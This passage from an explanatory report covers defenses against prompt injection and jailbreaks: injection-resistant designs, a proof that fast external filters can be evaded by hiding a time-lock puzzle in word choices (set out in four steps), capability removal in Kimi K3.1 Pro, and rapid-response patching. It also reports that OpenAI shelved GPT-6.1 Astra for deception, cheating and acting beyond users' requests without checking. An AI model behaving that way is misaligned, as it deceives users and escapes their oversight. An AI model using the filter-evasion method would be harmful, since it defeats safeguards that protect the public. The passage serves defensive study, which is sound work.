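The defenses reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, so an agent that used to finish 80 tasks out of 100 would finish only 48 to 62.

AutoPI developed these injections against the undefended model and did not adapt them to the defenses, so Damianakis and Psounis treat the percentages as a lower bound. Replayed attacks can make a defense look much stronger than it is, as they did for Gemini 2.5. Some better evidence for these three defenses comes from AutoDojo, an attacker that does adapt, which also stayed below 10% against each of them.

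Damianakis and Psounis argue that rewriting injections can't test a design like CaMeL, because such a design resists injected text by construction. A red team can still attack what the guarantee depends on by looking for actions that no policy covers, wrong labels, and harm that an attacker can do through permitted actions. For example, the developer of the email assistant may have written a policy for sending messages but forgotten that a calendar invitation can also carry an attachment to a stranger. A gap like this is easier to fix than a jailbreak, since an engineer can read the policy, correct it and check that the new version covers invitations.

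### Why jailbreaks are harder to design away

CaMeL can ignore an outsider's instructions because the outsider has no authority and its interpreter can identify outside text by how it arrived. But in a jailbreak, the harmful request comes from the user, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow. A criminal and an engineer testing a repair might use exactly the same words to ask for code that exploits the same software flaw, and no label on the text would distinguish them.

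Enforcing a rule against jailbreaks would require judging whether an answer is harmful, which ordinary code can't do. Developers therefore use other AI models for this, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but attackers can sometimes fool those models too.

The museum from the earlier examples can remove the treasure-hunt answers from its chatbot and store them in a separate program that only tells visitors whether a guess is right. Visitors could still guess repeatedly, but they couldn't get the answers out of the chatbot with a bedtime story or any other prompt, because it wouldn't have them. This fix works because the chatbot doesn't need the answers to do its job. It wouldn't work for a general-purpose model's knowledge of chemistry or programming, which the model needs because most people who ask about those subjects have good reasons.

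### A proof about filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models can't be made safe by any fast filter that inspects prompts from outside the model.

Their proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, a message locked so that opening it takes a certain amount of computing. One way to make such a puzzle, published in 1996, starts with a number N, the product of two large secret primes. The key to the message is

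2^(2^t) mod N

which is the remainder after dividing 2^(2^t) by N. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with 2 and square it t times, keeping only the remainder each time. Each squaring needs the result of the last, so using more computers shouldn't help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. If t is a million and N has 2,048 binary digits, the maker needs about 2,000 steps to compute the key and everyone else needs a million.

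An attacker could use such a puzzle to get a forbidden request past a filter:

1. The attacker locks the request in a puzzle that the model has time to open but the filter does not.
2. The attacker hides the puzzle in an innocent prompt. Ordinary writing is full of free choices, such as "big" or "large", and each choice can represent a binary digit of the puzzle.
3. The filter sees a normal prompt and lets it through.
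4. The model reads the digits from the choice of words, opens the puzzle and carries out the request.

If a fast filter could tell these prompts from harmless ones, it could also solve the puzzle, which is supposed to be impossible in the time the filter has.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts vary enough to leave room for the puzzle, and that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals when it checks a prompt. Ball and colleagues defend the assumption about speed by arguing that a developer who had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter as the model.

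The least realistic assumption is that the model decodes word choices, solves puzzles and follows the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues designed a model to do this and concede that its behavior may be contrived, but they argue that similar weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw that had once seemed only theoretical to steal more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A simpler version of their attack, using a code that the filter can't read, is also quite plausible.

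The paper also considers two ways around the result. A filter could reword every prompt, which might scramble the hidden digits, but this fails if the attacker can hide digits in a way that survives that kind of rewording. The developer could instead check the model's answers. The paper proves that this can also fail, even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only when the harm is hard to recognize from the answer. A filter for obviously dangerous answers would still work.

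The proof doesn't apply to safeguards that use the model's internals, such as safety training and the version of Anthropic's classifiers that reads the model's internal activity. It also shows only that undetectable attacks exist for certain models, not how often anyone would find one for a real product. A filter that takes experts 100 hours to get past is still useful, even if no filter can be perfect.

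### Removing the ability

If a model can't do something harmful, a jailbreak can't make it do so. Removing the capability is especially attractive for open-weight models, whose users can remove trained refusals. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack-related material from the training data before the open release. Moonshot then ran its own test of how many real software flaws each model could exploit.

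| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model couldn't solve, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved far more tasks than its predecessor. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by less than ten points.

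The likely reason is that hacking depends on general programming skill. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training across hundreds of areas, including coding. A model that gets better at finding and fixing bugs will probably also get better at exploiting them. Removing an ability should work better when it depends on a few specific facts, like the treasure-hunt answers, than when it draws on skills the model needs for other work.

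The cuts may have had even less effect on misuse than on the test score, because a criminal could use DeepSeek's slightly higher-scoring model instead. Someone could also train a downloaded copy of K3.1 Pro on the missing material. This training takes more work than a jailbreak, so the cuts may still discourage people with little skill or money.

### The best case for fast patching

A developer that can't rule out jailbreaks can try to block each new one before it does much damage. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works when the developer has seen only one example of an attack.

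Researchers started with six known jailbreak strategies, such as writing the request in a cipher or leading up to it over several messages. They gave a language model an example of each strategy, and it wrote about 1,000 similar attacks per strategy with other harmful requests. They then trained a filter on these attacks and on harmless messages, to check prompts before they reach the main model.

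The filter reduced attack success by 99.6% on new attacks that used the same version of a strategy as its training examples, and by 93.6% on variants it had not seen. For the cipher strategy, for example, the filter was trained on two other codes and tested on Morse code. Refusals of harmless messages hardly rose, although the filter's training had included messages from the same collection as the test.

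They also had a language model write text patterns to block, a more sophisticated version of blocking a phrase. The patterns worked well against the version of each attack strategy the model had seen but much less well against variants. Generating more examples per attack greatly improved the trained filter. So a patch can cover much more than the attack that prompted it if the developer uses that attack to generate many others.

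Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker probed the new filter for gaps. The filter had also seen an example of every strategy in the test, and it might do much worse against one that nobody had reported.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much speed matters. Suppose an attacker needs s hours to find a new jailbreak, and the developer needs r hours to notice and block it. If the attacker then starts searching again immediately, the share of the time in which the attacker has a working jailbreak is

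r / (r + s)

The table uses two search times from tests of deployed systems: the seven hours an AISI expert needed, and the 100 hours attackers needed to break the second version of Anthropic's classifiers.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Blocked after 24 hours | Blocked after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 77% | 12.5% |
| 100 hours | 19% | 1% |

Fast patching and stronger safeguards therefore work well together. But the formula assumes a single attacker with no jailbreaks in reserve, and patches that completely stop each method. Several attackers, or one who saves up jailbreaks, would do better than the formula predicts.

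The developer also has to notice the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower review can recognize harmful answers after the model has given them. That may be soon enough to cut off a criminal who needs weeks of help with a cyberattack, but if a single answer is enough to do the damage, blocking later ones won't prevent it, however quickly the developer acts.

AISI gives quick repair part of the credit for the progress on biological misuse, which is some evidence that it helps in practice. Companies also keep looking for new jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, for example, describes how the company continues to test for them and fix what it finds.

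### Deciding not to release

A developer can also use a finding to decide who gets access to a model, and when. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model designed to work on difficult tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, added monitoring of the whole course of a task, and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing.

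Isolation can remove a whole class of failures. As long as the isolation holds, a model with no route to the internet can't attack an outside company from its training environment, whatever it has learned to do. Pausing gives a developer time for changes that would be hard to make while the model is running. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen the systems it trains models on, including their isolation and network controls. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one on August 28.

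On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. That would have made these faults more serious, because users are less likely to notice a model overstepping when they leave it to work alone.

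This case shows that test results can stop a release, even of a model that a leading company expected to be a major improvement. Feffer and colleagues found no such outcome in the six red-teaming exercises they reviewed in 2024.

Shelving a model protects customers from all of its failures, including those nobody has found. But customers also lose everything useful the model could have done, so a company can't respond to every finding this way. Shelving also doesn't protect the company's staff and systems if they keep using the model. Jain said OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI will also need to find out why the model deceived people, or it may train the same tendency into a later model.
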